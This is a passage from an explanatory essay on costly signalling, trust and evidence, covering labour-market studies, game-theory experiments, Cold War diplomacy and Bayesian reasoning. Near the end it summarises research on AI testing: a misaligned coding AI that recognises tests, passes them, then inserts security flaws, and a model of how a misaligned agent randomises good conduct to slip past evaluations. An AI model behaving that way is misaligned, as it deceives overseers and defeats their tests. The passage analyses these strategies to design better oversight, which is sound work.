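Galdin and Silbert then estimated who would gain and lose if the signal disappeared completely. They built a model of the market before ChatGPT, in which effort costs able workers less, as education does in Spence's model, and simulated the same market without written applications. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect also depended on what it cost a worker to do the job, and therefore on how little he could afford to charge. The changes in how often employers hired each group were:

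| | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Ablest fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

Without the signal, workers had to compete more on price, which put able workers at a disadvantage because they tended to have higher costs. Their reputation on the website did not help much, because everything employers could see, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were 4% worse off. Employers were very slightly better off, because the lower wages more than made up for hiring less able workers.

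These gains and losses come from a simulation, not from records of whom employers hired after ChatGPT appeared. On the real website, the signal had lost much, but not all, of its value by 2024. The study is about ability and effort, so it doesn't show that dishonest applicants gained. But a tool that makes effort unnecessary would likewise help an opportunist who wants to look conscientious.

People also use AI to write messages that others take as evidence of character. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments, with a total of 399 participants, about messages from an imaginary friend called John. Some messages carried a label saying AI had helped write them. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to send the message. The researchers divided the warm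 person's rating by the sum of the two ratings, so 0.5 means the message is no evidence either way. An apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. A message blaming the participant averaged 0.39 without the label and 0.50 with it, but this second difference was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, participants rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale. The AI label lowered his rating from 5.8 to 4.8 when he apologised and from 5.6 to 4.8 when he said thank you. It made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed the participant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat a labelled message as weaker evidence about the sender, whether the message is kind or unkind. If people just disliked the use of AI, the label should have lowered all four ratings. When participants explained why John had used AI, they usually said that he needed help finding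 the right words, and rarely that he didn't care.

ChatGPT generated all the messages, including those without a label. A sender who hid their use of AI would therefore have received full credit for the apology, about a point more than one who admitted it. Voluntary labels thus penalise senders who are honest about using AI and give opportunists a reason to leave the label off.

### How successful signals wear out

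Employers on Freelancer.com took time to adjust. Before ChatGPT, 3 extra points on the tailoring score raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. That increase began to shrink after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the website introduced its own tool. New technology caused this decline, but a signal can also lose its value because it succeeded.

Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) simulated this process in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. Each agent can send any of 100 signals, which have different costs but no fixed meaning. Each agent also has a rule that determines which signals make it cooperate. Agents meet in pairs, and those that earn more leave more offspring, which inherit their strategies with occasional random changes.

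Suppose that, by chance, many agents come to cooperate with anyone who sends a certain signal. Agents then benefit from sending the signal, even if it is costly, so its use spreads. But agents can send it and give nothing in return. As more of them do so, cooperating with senders becomes less beneficial, and agents stop responding to the signal. By then, another signal may have begun to attract cooperation. Salahshour called this a "signaling war" in an earlier version of the model.

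How long a signal lasts depends on who gains more from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games in the simulations, an agent always earns more by defecting (refusing to cooperate). Two agents that cooperate earn 3 each, and two that defect earn 1 each. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 5. A partner's cooperation is worth 4 to a defector, which earns 5 instead of 1, but only 3 to a cooperator, which earns 3 instead of 0. This is the problem described earlier, that trust is worth more to a thief. The most costly signals reduce the sender's payoff by about 0.5. A defector gains by sending one if it raises the chance of a cooperative partner by more than 12.5 percentage points, while a cooperator needs an increase of almost 17 points.

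The reverse is true in the stag hunt, a game in which the best response to cooperation is to cooperate. Two cooperators earn 5 each, and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player cooperates, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. A partner's cooperation therefore raises a cooperator's payoff by 5 but a defector's by only 2.

The simulation results are consistent with this difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived, but agents defected more often than they cooperated, and the most common signals kept changing. In the stag hunt, nearly all agents cooperated and settled on a few low-cost signals. When agents met only their neighbours on a grid, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma increased because agents that responded to the same signals could form clusters.

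Abolhasani and colleagues studied simulated agents in a model where each signal costs every sender the same. The results therefore don't apply directly to a signal such as a guarantee, which costs a dishonest dealer more than an honest one. Such a signal should last longer, at least until dishonest dealers find a way to offer guarantees without paying for the repairs.

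## How observers misread honest signals

Observers who know that opportunists can imitate a signal have reason to be wary, but a wary observer may also dismiss a real sacrifice. Suppose an employee turns down a better-paid job because he has promised to finish a project. His employer could miss the meaning of this in four ways:

- She never hears about the other job.
- She hears about it but thinks it paid only slightly more.
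- She thinks he stayed because his wife works nearby.
- She has already made up her mind about him.

He could tell her about the offer himself, but then he might seem to want credit for refusing it. Underestimating the cost can be as bad as not seeing it. In the survey about Country X, Quek found that a small sunk cost made a threat no more believable than no sunk cost did, so a sender may gain no credibility from a high cost that observers think is low.

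A signal is weaker evidence of trustworthiness when something else could explain it, even if the observer sees everything the person gave up. A gift, for example, is less convincing when it might be strategic. Similarly, if family ties would keep many employees from moving whether or not they were honest, an employer is right to give an employee less credit for staying. But she is making a mistake if he has no family in the area and she could have found that out by asking.

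### A threat that nobody heeds

Three experiments by Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, tested whether observers respond to a cost when they can see it and nothing else could explain it. In the main game, a sender threatens to fight over a prize unless the observer stays out. Half of all senders are determined and always carry out the threat, and the other half are bluffers who never do. The sender can make the threat for free or pay 2 points to make it. Before that payment, the sender and the observer earn:

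| | Observer stays out | Observer confronts the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Determined sender | 10 and 6 | 4 and 2 |
| Bluffer | 3 and 6 | 2 and 10 |

A bluffer who sends the costly signal gets at most 1 point, while one who doesn't gets at least 2. Bluffers should therefore never send it, and an observer who works this out should stay out whenever they see the signal.

Senders behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Among American adults who played online, 30% of determined senders paid, compared with 11% of bluffers. Among students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the figures were 49% and 10%. But online observers stayed out almost as often after free threats (51%) as after paid ones (55%). The MIT students stayed out after 71% of paid threats and 56% of free ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

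This left both sides worse off. A determined sender gains 6 points if the observer stays out, so paying 2 points makes sense only if it makes the observer at least 33 percentage points more likely to stay out. The difference was 4 percentage points online and 15 among the students, so determined senders would have done better not to pay.

The online observers faced threats from an earlier group, in which 9 of 15 determined senders and 3 of 15 bluffers had paid. A paid threat was therefore genuine 75% of the time, and a free one 33% of the time. An observer who stayed out after paid threats and confronted the rest would have earned 6.8 points on average, while one who ignored the payment would have earned 6.

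One possible explanation is that observers had the harder task. A sender only had to consider his own position, while an observer had to work out what two types of sender would do. When asked afterwards, the MIT students did rate paid threats as more believable than free ones, with ratings of 3.8 and 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. But another group of online observers, who didn't know what each type of sender could earn and so couldn't work out who would pay, responded to the payment at least as much as the others. They stayed out after 62% of paid threats and 45% of free ones, though this difference was not statistically significant either.

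The experiments were small enough that they could have missed a moderate effect, and the stakes were at most a few dollars, so they are better evidence that senders overestimate how much a cost will impress people than that costs impress no one. Politicians do seem to respond to costly signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, a 2018 survey experiment by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, both members of the Israeli parliament and the Israeli public found threats more believable when a leader had sunk costs or tied his hands. How much the politicians believed a signal varied with their outlook on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience.

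### Who needs reassurance and who accepts it

People's outlook also affects whether costly signals reassure them. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The people most likely to change their minds in response to costly signals were those who least needed reassurance, so the signals pushed opinions further apart.

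Kertzer and colleagues see this as *motivated scepticism*, a tendency to accept information that fits one's general beliefs and dismiss information that doesn't. A government trying to reassure a divided country may then persuade mainly people already inclined to believe it.

Americans also seem to weigh friendly and hostile acts differently. In another survey experiment, *Quick on the Draw*, a representative sample judged what foreign states intended by moving their troops. Respondents took mobilising even a small part of an army as evidence of hostility, but did not see withdrawing even a large part as conciliatory.

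### Bias or a strong prior?

People who start with different beliefs should reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose one observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign government is honest, and another thinks there is a 5% chance. Both see the government do something that an honest government is six times as likely to do as a dishonest one. The first observer's estimate should rise to 86% and the second's to 24%. The gap between them grows from 45 percentage points to 62 even though both multiplied the odds by six, as Bayes' rule requires, so polarisation alone does not prove that either observer is biased.

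Keren Yarhi-Milo describes a stricter test in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). If two observers start with the same beliefs and are equally sure of them, a costly signal should affect both similarly. If it doesn't, at least one may be biased. But even this test can mislead, because the observers may have different information about what an aggressor would do. An observer who knows that a government is nearly bankrupt has good reason to be less impressed when it cuts its army.

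An observer can check her reasoning by asking in advance what she would conclude from each possible act. Suppose she thinks a rival has a 5% chance of being peaceful and a 20% chance of cutting its army. If a refusal would lower her estimate that the rival is peaceful to 3%, a cut must raise it to 13%, because her current estimate must equal the average of the two later estimates, weighted by the probability of each act. She can't consistently treat a refusal as evidence of aggression and a cut as a trick that leaves her estimate unchanged.

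The same reasoning applies to the American respondents who were alarmed by small mobilisations but unmoved by large withdrawals. Some asymmetry is reasonable, because an aggressor may withdraw troops to lower its rival's guard, while a peaceful state has less reason to feign hostility by mobilising. Yoder gives other reasons for caution, such as the difficulty of trusting a state that is still growing stronger. But he points out that in most models of reassurance the greediest states don't hide their aims, because they would rather take what they want now than wait. A large withdrawal should therefore make an immediate attack seem less likely, even to an observer who still expects trouble later.

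### Signals and indices

Observers may also disagree about what counts as evidence. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Robert Jervis distinguished signals from *indices*. He used "signal" more narrowly than economists do, for statements and acts whose meaning depends on a shared understanding, such as a diplomatic protest or the recall of an ambassador. Honest and dishonest governments can send these equally easily. An index is behaviour that the observer believes is closely tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions, and therefore hard to fake. Jervis would class much of what economists call costly signalling as indices.

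What an observer learns from an act depends on what she believes about it. Some officials think that governments start foreign wars to distract people from problems at home. As Yarhi-Milo explains, such an official will treat riots in a rival's capital as a reliable index of aggression, because no government would stage riots against itself to mislead foreigners. A colleague who rejects the theory will learn nothing about the rival's foreign policy from the same riots. A sender who wants to be believed therefore has to know which acts his observer thinks are hard to fake. Even an act that is hard to fake won't help him if she sees no connection between it and his intentions.

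### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

Yarhi-Milo compared three accounts of how governments judge an adversary's long-term intentions. In the first, they look for costly behaviour, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining an organisation whose rules bind its members. In the second, they look at the adversary's armed forces, especially large changes in them. Her own account, the *selective attention thesis*, is that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different things, and that neither judges intentions simply by how costly the adversary's behaviour is.

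She argues that leaders pay most attention to vivid, personal information, above all their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, even though friendly conversation is not a costly signal. They are reluctant to rely on weapons counts or military manuals, however reliable. Leaders who already distrust an adversary tend to explain a costly concession as a deception or as a response to economic or political trouble at home. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, prioritize collecting data on weapons. They become expert at interpreting these data and then use them to predict intentions as well as strength.

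She tested the three accounts on British judgments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War and American judgments of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan, using interviews with former officials and more than 30,000 archival documents. The evidence strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* about her later book, she argues that leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations in favour of what they learn in meetings.

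Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish whether the observers were right, so her findings don't show which kind of evidence is better. Both have weaknesses. A count of tanks measures what a state could do, but a peaceful state may have many tanks because it is afraid. A leader can ask questions in a meeting, but may also be charmed by a skilled opportunist.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

On 7 December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced unilateral cuts to the Soviet military in a speech to the United Nations. The Soviet Union would reduce its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years. It would also remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union, and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them.

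The cuts reduced his bargaining power, because talks with NATO about reducing armies in Europe were about to begin and he could have traded his tanks for Western ones. They also weakened his hold on Eastern Europe, where communist governments relied on Soviet troops as a last resort. But a smaller army would save money that the Soviet economy badly needed, so he sacrificed less overall than you would think from the number of tanks.

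Outsiders found it harder to see what Gorbachev was risking at home. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet general staff, left his post at the time of the speech. His departure looked like a protest, but he then became an adviser to Gorbachev.

American officials read the announcement differently. Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told a Senate committee that people would have called his analysts crazy if they had predicted such a cut a week earlier. Brent Scowcroft, the incoming national security adviser, was unconvinced. In January 1989 he said on television that the Cold War was not over and suggested that Gorbachev wanted to make trouble within the Western alliance. The new president, George H. W. Bush, ordered a review of policy towards the Soviet Union, which took several months.

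Ronald Reagan had much less to learn from the cuts. When reporters in Moscow asked him that spring about calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", he said he had been talking about another time. He had met Gorbachev at four summits by then, which fits Yarhi-Milo's account of how leaders form their views. But Gorbachev had also signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles and had begun to withdraw from Afghanistan, so it's hard to say how much the meetings changed Reagan's mind.

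A sceptic could reasonably call the cuts small. By NATO's count, the Soviet Union and its allies had over 50,000 tanks in Europe and the West had about 16,000, so the Soviet side would still have more than twice as many after the cuts. A sceptic could also say that even an aggressor would need to save money if its economy were failing.

But an aggressor could have saved money without weakening his ability to attack as much. He could have disbanded infantry units deep inside the Soviet Union, scrapped his oldest tanks, or demanded Western cuts in exchange. Gorbachev promised to withdraw assault troops and river-crossing equipment from Eastern Europe, which an army would need for a rapid advance into West Germany but rarely for defense. An aggressor would have wanted to keep these most of all. The choice of units was therefore better evidence of Gorbachev's intentions than the total cut of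 500,000 troops.

In May 1989, Bush said he wanted a new relationship with Moscow but that Moscow would have to earn it, including by allowing Eastern Europe to choose its own future. That condition was tested within months, when Poland got a non-communist prime minister in August. By the end of the year, communist rule had collapsed across most of the region. The Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany when the Berlin Wall opened in November, but it did not use them. Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta in December and spoke of cooperation.

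An example with numbers shows why the events of 1989 could persuade a sceptic when the speech had not. Suppose an official initially saw a 20% chance that Gorbachev wanted lasting cooperation. If a sincere leader was twice as likely as an aggressor to make the cuts, the official should have raised his estimate to 33%. If a sincere leader was also ten times as likely to let Eastern Europe go, the official should then have raised it to 83%. With these numbers, Scowcroft's caution in January was reasonable, but an official who did not raise his estimate at all after the speech would have been mistaken.

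Personal contact may also have mattered. Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, got to know the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, during the same months. Because the meetings and the costly acts happened at the same time, it is impossible to tell from this case which of them changed more minds.

### Seeing honesty that isn't there

Leaders who rely on meetings assume that they can tell from a conversation whom to trust. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) tested this ability in 105 American college students. Groups of three same-sex strangers talked for ten minutes about whatever they liked. Each student then decided, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or give it up so that the other person would get $6. The students didn't know about this game while they talked, so they had no reason to act trustworthy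 for its sake.

The students gave up the money in 66% of cases. More than 90% of them treated both partners alike, so partners had a fairly consistent difference between people to detect. But when the students guessed what their partners had done, they were right 109 times out of 206, compared with about 108 expected by chance. If they had ignored the conversation and always guessed that the partner had been generous, they would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

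The students seem to have based their guesses on their own behaviour. In 87% of cases, they expected a partner to treat them as they had treated the partner. They had made their own choices first, so some who had kept the money may have justified it by assuming that their partners had too.

Charm may also have misled the students. When the researchers controlled for each student's own choice, they found that students were more likely to expect generosity from people who scored higher on a measure of callousness and manipulation. This result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers also controlled for gestures. Four gestures that an earlier study had linked to untrustworthiness, including crossing the arms and touching the face, did not predict who kept the money.

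Other students watched the conversations on video. Those who didn't know beforehand that they would have to judge anyone were right 228 times out of 409. About 210 would be expected by chance, and the difference was just short of statistical significance. Their advantage came entirely from judging people of the opposite sex. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it may not be real.

Several earlier experiments did find that people could predict a stranger's choice after talking to him. In one, participants talked for half an hour and could promise to cooperate in the game. Manson and colleagues note that the task then becomes detecting a lie about a stated plan rather than judging character through small talk. A diplomat who asks direct questions over several meetings may therefore do better than the students, but a pleasant first impression is very weak evidence.

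People can also give too much weight to a real cost, as they did with punishers who could have helped instead. In *Real-effort and Communication*, Bradley (2024) tested promises that took different amounts of effort to send. People trusted the sender more often when the promise had taken more effort, but those senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked, recipients did not say that promises that took more effort were more likely to be sincere. They may have trusted the sender for another reason, such as feeling that the effort deserved a reward.

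## How much weight an observer should give a costly act

An observer should weigh a costly act by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a trustworthy person is to perform the act than an untrustworthy one. People who trusted a promise because it had taken more effort gave the effort too much weight, while others gave too little weight to a payment that bluffers could not afford. Whether this evidence is enough to justify trust depends on what the observer could lose.

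### When a mistake would be ruinous

Suppose an investor is deciding whether to hand her savings to a fund manager. An honest manager would earn her 5% more than the bank does, and an opportunist would take everything. She could lose 20 times what she could gain, so she should hire him only if the probability that he is honest is above 20/21, or about 95%. If she starts from even odds, she needs evidence that favours honesty by more than 20 to 1, or more than 80 to 1 if she starts by thinking that only one manager in five is honest.

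Few acts are that informative. Even if every honest manager performs an act, its likelihood ratio is only 20 when one opportunist in 20 also performs it. So if the observer starts from even odds, a single act can persuade her only if fewer than 5% of opportunists would perform it.

She also has to allow for having misunderstood the act. Suppose the manager puts most of his own money into the fund, and she thinks all honest managers but only 1% of opportunists would do this. If she has understood the act correctly, the likelihood ratio is 100. But suppose there is a 10% chance that she has missed something that would lead every opportunist to make the same investment, such as a side agreement that lets him take his money out first. The chance that an opportunist invests is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%, and the likelihood ratio is only about 9. She would learn more by checking for a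 side agreement than by waiting for him to make another expensive gesture.

She also needs less evidence if she limits her possible loss. If an insurer would repay three-quarters of anything he stole, her possible loss would be only five times her possible gain. The threshold would fall to 83%, and a likelihood ratio just above 5 would be enough if she started from even odds.

### Several acts, one motive

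An observer who has seen several costly acts should multiply their likelihood ratios only if the acts are unrelated among honest people and among opportunists. Suppose the manager gives to charity, turns down a bonus and works unpaid for a local school. All honest managers do each of these things, and one opportunist in six does. If the three acts are unrelated among opportunists, they favour honesty by 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 to 1, and an investor who started from even odds can be more than 99% sure that the manager is honest.

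But the same opportunists may perform all three acts. Suppose one opportunist in six hopes to attract large sums and will do whatever makes him look honest, while the others do nothing. The charitable gift then favours honesty by 6 to 1, and the other two acts add no further evidence, because every opportunist who made the gift also does the rest. The investor can be only 86% sure that he is honest, however many such acts she sees. Sobel's patient deceiver, who tells the truth until he can gain enough by lying, is this kind of opportunist.

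To combine the acts correctly, the investor should take them in order and ask how likely each one is from an opportunist who has already performed the earlier ones. If half of the opportunists who gave to charity would also turn down the bonus, and half of those would also work for the school, the three acts favour honesty by 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 to 1, which is just above her threshold.

An observer learns most from a further act when the motive that could explain the earlier ones gives no reason for it. For example, someone who plans to steal his clients' money has good reason to give to charity, because it helps him attract clients, but no reason to let an independent bank hold their money where he can't reach it.

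Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give an extreme example. A company runs 1,000 tests on an AI system that writes computer code. The company thinks the system is equally likely to be aligned (aiming to write secure code) or misaligned (preferring to introduce security flaws). If a misaligned system had an independent 1% chance of introducing a flaw in each task, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so 1,000 clean results would reduce the odds that the system is misaligned to less than 1 to 20,000.

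If a misaligned system can recognise the tests and its goals depend only on what it does afterwards, it will pass all of them, so 1,000 clean results are no evidence of alignment. If there is a 5% chance that a misaligned system would recognise the tests, the clean results favour alignment by only about 20 to 1. Another 1,000 tests of the same sort would leave that figure almost unchanged, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the system can recognise them.

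### What higher stakes do to the evidence

The investor needs stronger evidence when she has more at stake. Unfortunately, conduct tends to become weaker evidence of character as the sender's own stakes rise.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model senders who differ in their natural action and their gaming ability. A sender's *natural action* is what he would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it. His gaming ability is how easily he can produce the behaviour that observers reward. The observer sees only what the sender does, which depends on both. As the reward for looking good rises, the sender's behaviour reveals more about his gaming ability and less about his natural action.

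The arithmetic is the same as in Bénabou and Tirole's model of rewards, with gaming ability in place of the love of money. If character and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally, raising the incentive to look good from 1 to 3 cuts character's share of the differences in conduct from a half to a tenth. At high stakes, an observer who sees outstanding conduct learns mostly that the sender is good at producing it. A candidate who is exceptionally considerate throughout an interview for a well-paid job has shown that he knows how a considerate person behaves. His former colleagues may know better how considerate he is, because they saw him when he had less to gain.

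Additional observers can make this worse. Suppose a lender judges borrowers by how they have handled earlier debts, and then landlords and employers start checking the same records. Borrowers now have more reason to manage their records, so the lender may learn less from them than before. Frankel and Kartik describe this as a harm that new observers impose on existing ones. Publishing a good indicator of character can therefore make it less useful to those already using it.

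### Why an overseer might underuse good evidence

An *overseer* is an observer who can also set tests, rewards or rules in advance. For example, a bank is an overseer if it announces how it will score borrowers and offers lower interest rates for higher scores. The more weight the bank gives to borrowers' conduct in the score, the more reason borrowers have to game it.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much weight such an overseer should give. In their simplest example, character and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. We can also set both averages to zero without changing the result. If the bank gives conduct a weight of w, then:

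conduct = character + w × gaming ability

score = w × conduct

The bank wants the score to match character. The difference between them is w² × gaming ability − (1 − w) × character, so the average squared error is:

(1 − w)² + w⁴

If the bank ignores conduct, the weight w is 0 and the error is 1. The bank might instead study borrowers while their conduct doesn't affect their scores, find that conduct matches character perfectly, and set w to 1. Borrowers would then change their conduct to raise their scores, and the error would again be 1.

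A bank that noticed the gaming would collect new data and adjust. When borrowers are responding to a weight of w, the best weight is 1/(1 + w²), so a bank that had used a weight of 1 would switch to 0.5. Borrowers would then game less, and the bank would raise the weight to 0.8. Borrowers would game more in response, and the bank would lower it to 0.61. The changes get smaller until the weight settles at about 0.68, which is the best response to the conduct it produces. The error is then 0.32.

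The bank can do better by committing itself to a lower weight. The error formula reaches its minimum of 0.29 at a weight of about 0.59. At 0.68 the bank is making the best use of the data it has, so a slightly lower weight makes that use almost no worse, and it improves the data by reducing gaming. At 0.59, ignoring part of the evidence adds 0.03 to the error, but the error due to gaming falls from 0.32 to 0.26.

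The bank has to keep its promise to use a weight of 0.59, although it will be tempted not to. Once borrowers have acted on that expectation, the best weight for judging them is 0.74, which would reduce the error to 0.26. If the bank used the higher weight, borrowers would expect it to do so again and would game more, and the weight would drift back to 0.68. Competition also pushes the weight up, because a single bank that underused credit data would lose out to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a market with many banks to settle on the higher weight.

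In this example, commitment reduces the error by only about 9%. The gain is larger in some other cases, but there is none if everyone has the same gaming ability, because the bank can then subtract the gaming and recover each borrower's character exactly. The advice reverses if the overseer values gaming ability enough for its own sake. A college, for example, may want students who are good at preparing for exams because that skill could help them in their courses. With the figures used here, if gaming ability made up more than 38% of what the college wanted to measure, it should commit to giving exam results more weight than it would settle on by repeatedly adjusting to new data. This exception rarely applies when choosing whom to trust, since there is seldom a reason to want a skilled manipulator.

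The argument for underweighting a costly act applies only to an overseer whose rule senders know before they act. An observer who meets a sender once, after he has acted, can't make him act more honestly by discounting what he did, so she should give the act its full weight as evidence.

### Whether to accept excuses

A sender who fails to do something costly may have a good excuse, and the observer often can't check it. A colleague who says he was too ill to help with a difficult job might be telling the truth. The observer can excuse him or treat him like everyone else who didn't help.

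*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* compares these policies in a model where senders differ in *patience*, a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a patience of 0.5 values 2 units in the next round as much as 1 unit now. The model has two stages:

- Each sender decides whether to contribute to a shared task. Contributing normally costs him 0.5, but it costs 2 if he is in hardship. It is worth 0.75 to the others, so it is worthwhile for the group only when he is not in hardship.
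- He then meets a series of observers, one per round. Trusting him costs an observer 1 and gives him 2. He can return 2 to her at a cost of 1, or cheat and return nothing. Later observers know what he did and won't trust a cheat.

Observers see whether a sender contributed but not how hard it would have been for him. A sender who shirks when he is not in hardship may be mistaken for someone who is. We call the probability of this mistake his deniability and assume it is 0.4.

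A trusted sender can give up 1 to keep the next observer's trust, which is worth 2. He will do this if his patience is at least 0.5, so only senders this patient are trustworthy. Under a strict rule, observers trust only those who contributed to the shared task. A sender gives up 0.5 to contribute and secures trust worth 2, so everyone with a patience of at least 0.25 contributes unless they are in hardship. Under a lenient rule, observers also trust anyone who seems to have been in hardship. A shirker then has a 40% chance of being trusted anyway, so contributing gains him only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and he contributes only if his patience is at least 0.42.

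The strict rule therefore gets senders with a patience between 0.25 and 0.42 to do their share of the task, whereas they would shirk if observers accepted excuses. It doesn't make them trustworthy, because their patience is below 0.5 and they still cheat the first observer who trusts them.

An example shows why observers might still need the strict rule. Suppose there are 600 senders, whose patience ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and 120 of them are in hardship. Under the lenient rule, observers excuse these 120 and another 80 who shirk and pass as being in hardship. Only 60 of these 200 are trustworthy. An observer who pays 1 for a chance of getting 2 back breaks even only if at least half of the people she trusts are trustworthy, so she would do better to stop accepting excuses. Under the strict rule, 400 senders contribute and 280 of them are trustworthy, so she gains on average by trusting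 contributors.

Even perfectly reliable excuses would not help the observer much here. Patient and impatient people are equally likely to suffer hardship, so a true excuse is no evidence of character and leaves her with her starting estimate. Half of all senders in this population are trustworthy, so she would only break even. Leniency is reasonable if she would be willing to trust a stranger anyway. If instead 450 of the 600 senders were trustworthy and only 100 had a patience below 0.42, she would excuse 152 people, of whom 90, or 59%, would be trustworthy.

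The strict rule also has drawbacks. In the original population, 40 of the 120 people in hardship are patient enough to contribute anyway. Each gives up 2 units to produce 0.75, for a combined loss of 50 units. Another 20 are trustworthy but can't justify giving up so much, and observers wrongly refuse to trust them. The strict rule gets 80 more people who are not in hardship to contribute, but this gains only 20 units in total. If observers could have kept accepting excuses, the shared task would have produced 30 more units under the lenient rule.

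If an observer can check excuses, she may not have to choose between these drawbacks. A doctor's note or a hardship that everyone can see lowers deniability. The paper notes that women late in pregnancy often get a seat on public transport, while women early in pregnancy rarely do, although their needs are similar. But the paper contains no new data, and the model allows for doubtful excuses only once, at the start of the relationship.

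### Starting small

An overseer can also arrange a relationship so that an opportunist reveals himself while he can do little harm. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, the economist Joel Watson models two partners who are unsure of each other and jointly set the stakes over time. In the best outcomes, they generally start with low stakes and raise them gradually. Good and bad partners separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at first.

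The investor's problem shows why starting small can work. If she gives the manager only a hundredth of her savings, the trust threshold is still 95%, because her possible gain and loss shrink together. The trial is worthwhile because of what she learns. Suppose her savings are 100, an honest manager would earn her 5 a year, and she thinks there is only a 10% chance that he is honest. If every opportunist steals during the trial, it costs her about 0.9 on average. If an honest manager would then look after all her savings for ten years, he would earn her 50, so a 10% chance of finding one is worth 5. If the chance were only 1%, the trial would cost more than her expected gain, but a trial a tenth of the size would still be worthwhile.

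This works only if opportunists don't wait. An opportunist with a patience of 0.5, who values a gain next round at half the same gain now, will steal at once if the stakes less than double each round. If they rise by 80% a round, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 times what he could steal now. If they triple, he does better by behaving well until the next round. The overseer wants to raise the stakes quickly for the sake of honest partners, but she learns less if she does. Raising the stakes a hundredfold takes eight steps at 80% a round. If some opportunists have a patience of 0.8, she has to keep the increase below 25%, and at 20% a round it takes 26 steps.

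In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, the economists Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had pairs of participants play two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with fixed total stakes. In some sessions a computer divided the stakes between the rounds at random, and in others the players proposed the division. Pairs earned most when 33% to 38% of the stakes were in the first round, and players who could choose moved towards this division as they gained experience. These players also earned more than pairs who were assigned a similar division by the computer. Andreoni and colleagues leave open why choosing to start small produced more cooperation than being assigned a small start.

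The split between rounds that earns the most differs from the one that reveals the most. As in Kydd's model of reassurance, when the first round is smaller, more people who plan to defect later cooperate in it, so cooperation in the first round predicts cooperation in the second less reliably.

Companies also start small with new suppliers. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) describes a survey of American buyers in developing countries, who often placed a small order before a large one. One buyer said, "I do not invest in plant X but in Mr. Y." In Rauch and Watson's model, a trial is worth its cost and delay when the supplier's prospects are neither very good nor very bad, and buyers are more likely to run one when finding another supplier is expensive. Rauch and Watson add that a buyer learns more from a trial that resembles the order she eventually wants.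 These trials mainly test whether a supplier can deliver, but resemblance matters at least as much when the question is whether he wants to.

### Tests that look like real use

A sender who knows he is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers to check on shop staff, avoid this problem by hiding the test. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse a similar method for testing an AI agent. An overseer can run many copies of the agent, none of which remembers the others' tasks. If the tests also look exactly like real work, the agent can't tell whether it is being tested.

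In their model, the overseer runs a number of tests and then decides whether to put the agent to work on a single real task. An aligned agent always does what she wants. A misaligned one cares only about the real task. Suppose it gains 3 by misbehaving on that task and loses 1 by doing it properly, and gets 0 if she rejects it. If it could recognise the tests, it would pass them all and then misbehave. Since it can't, it has to behave well with the same probability, q, on every occasion. If the overseer accepts only agents that pass all N tests, a misaligned agent can expect to gain:

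q^N × (3 − 4q)

If q is 0, it never passes. If q is above 3/4, it loses by being accepted, because it has to do the real task properly too often. Its best choice lies in between:

| Number of tests | Chance of good conduct on each occasion | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 63% | 10% |
| 10 | 68% | 2% |

Chen and colleagues distinguish two benefits of testing. The tests screen out misaligned agents, and they discipline any that pass, because an agent that thinks it might still be in a test has a reason to behave well during real work. The overseer can make the screening as accurate as she likes by running more tests.

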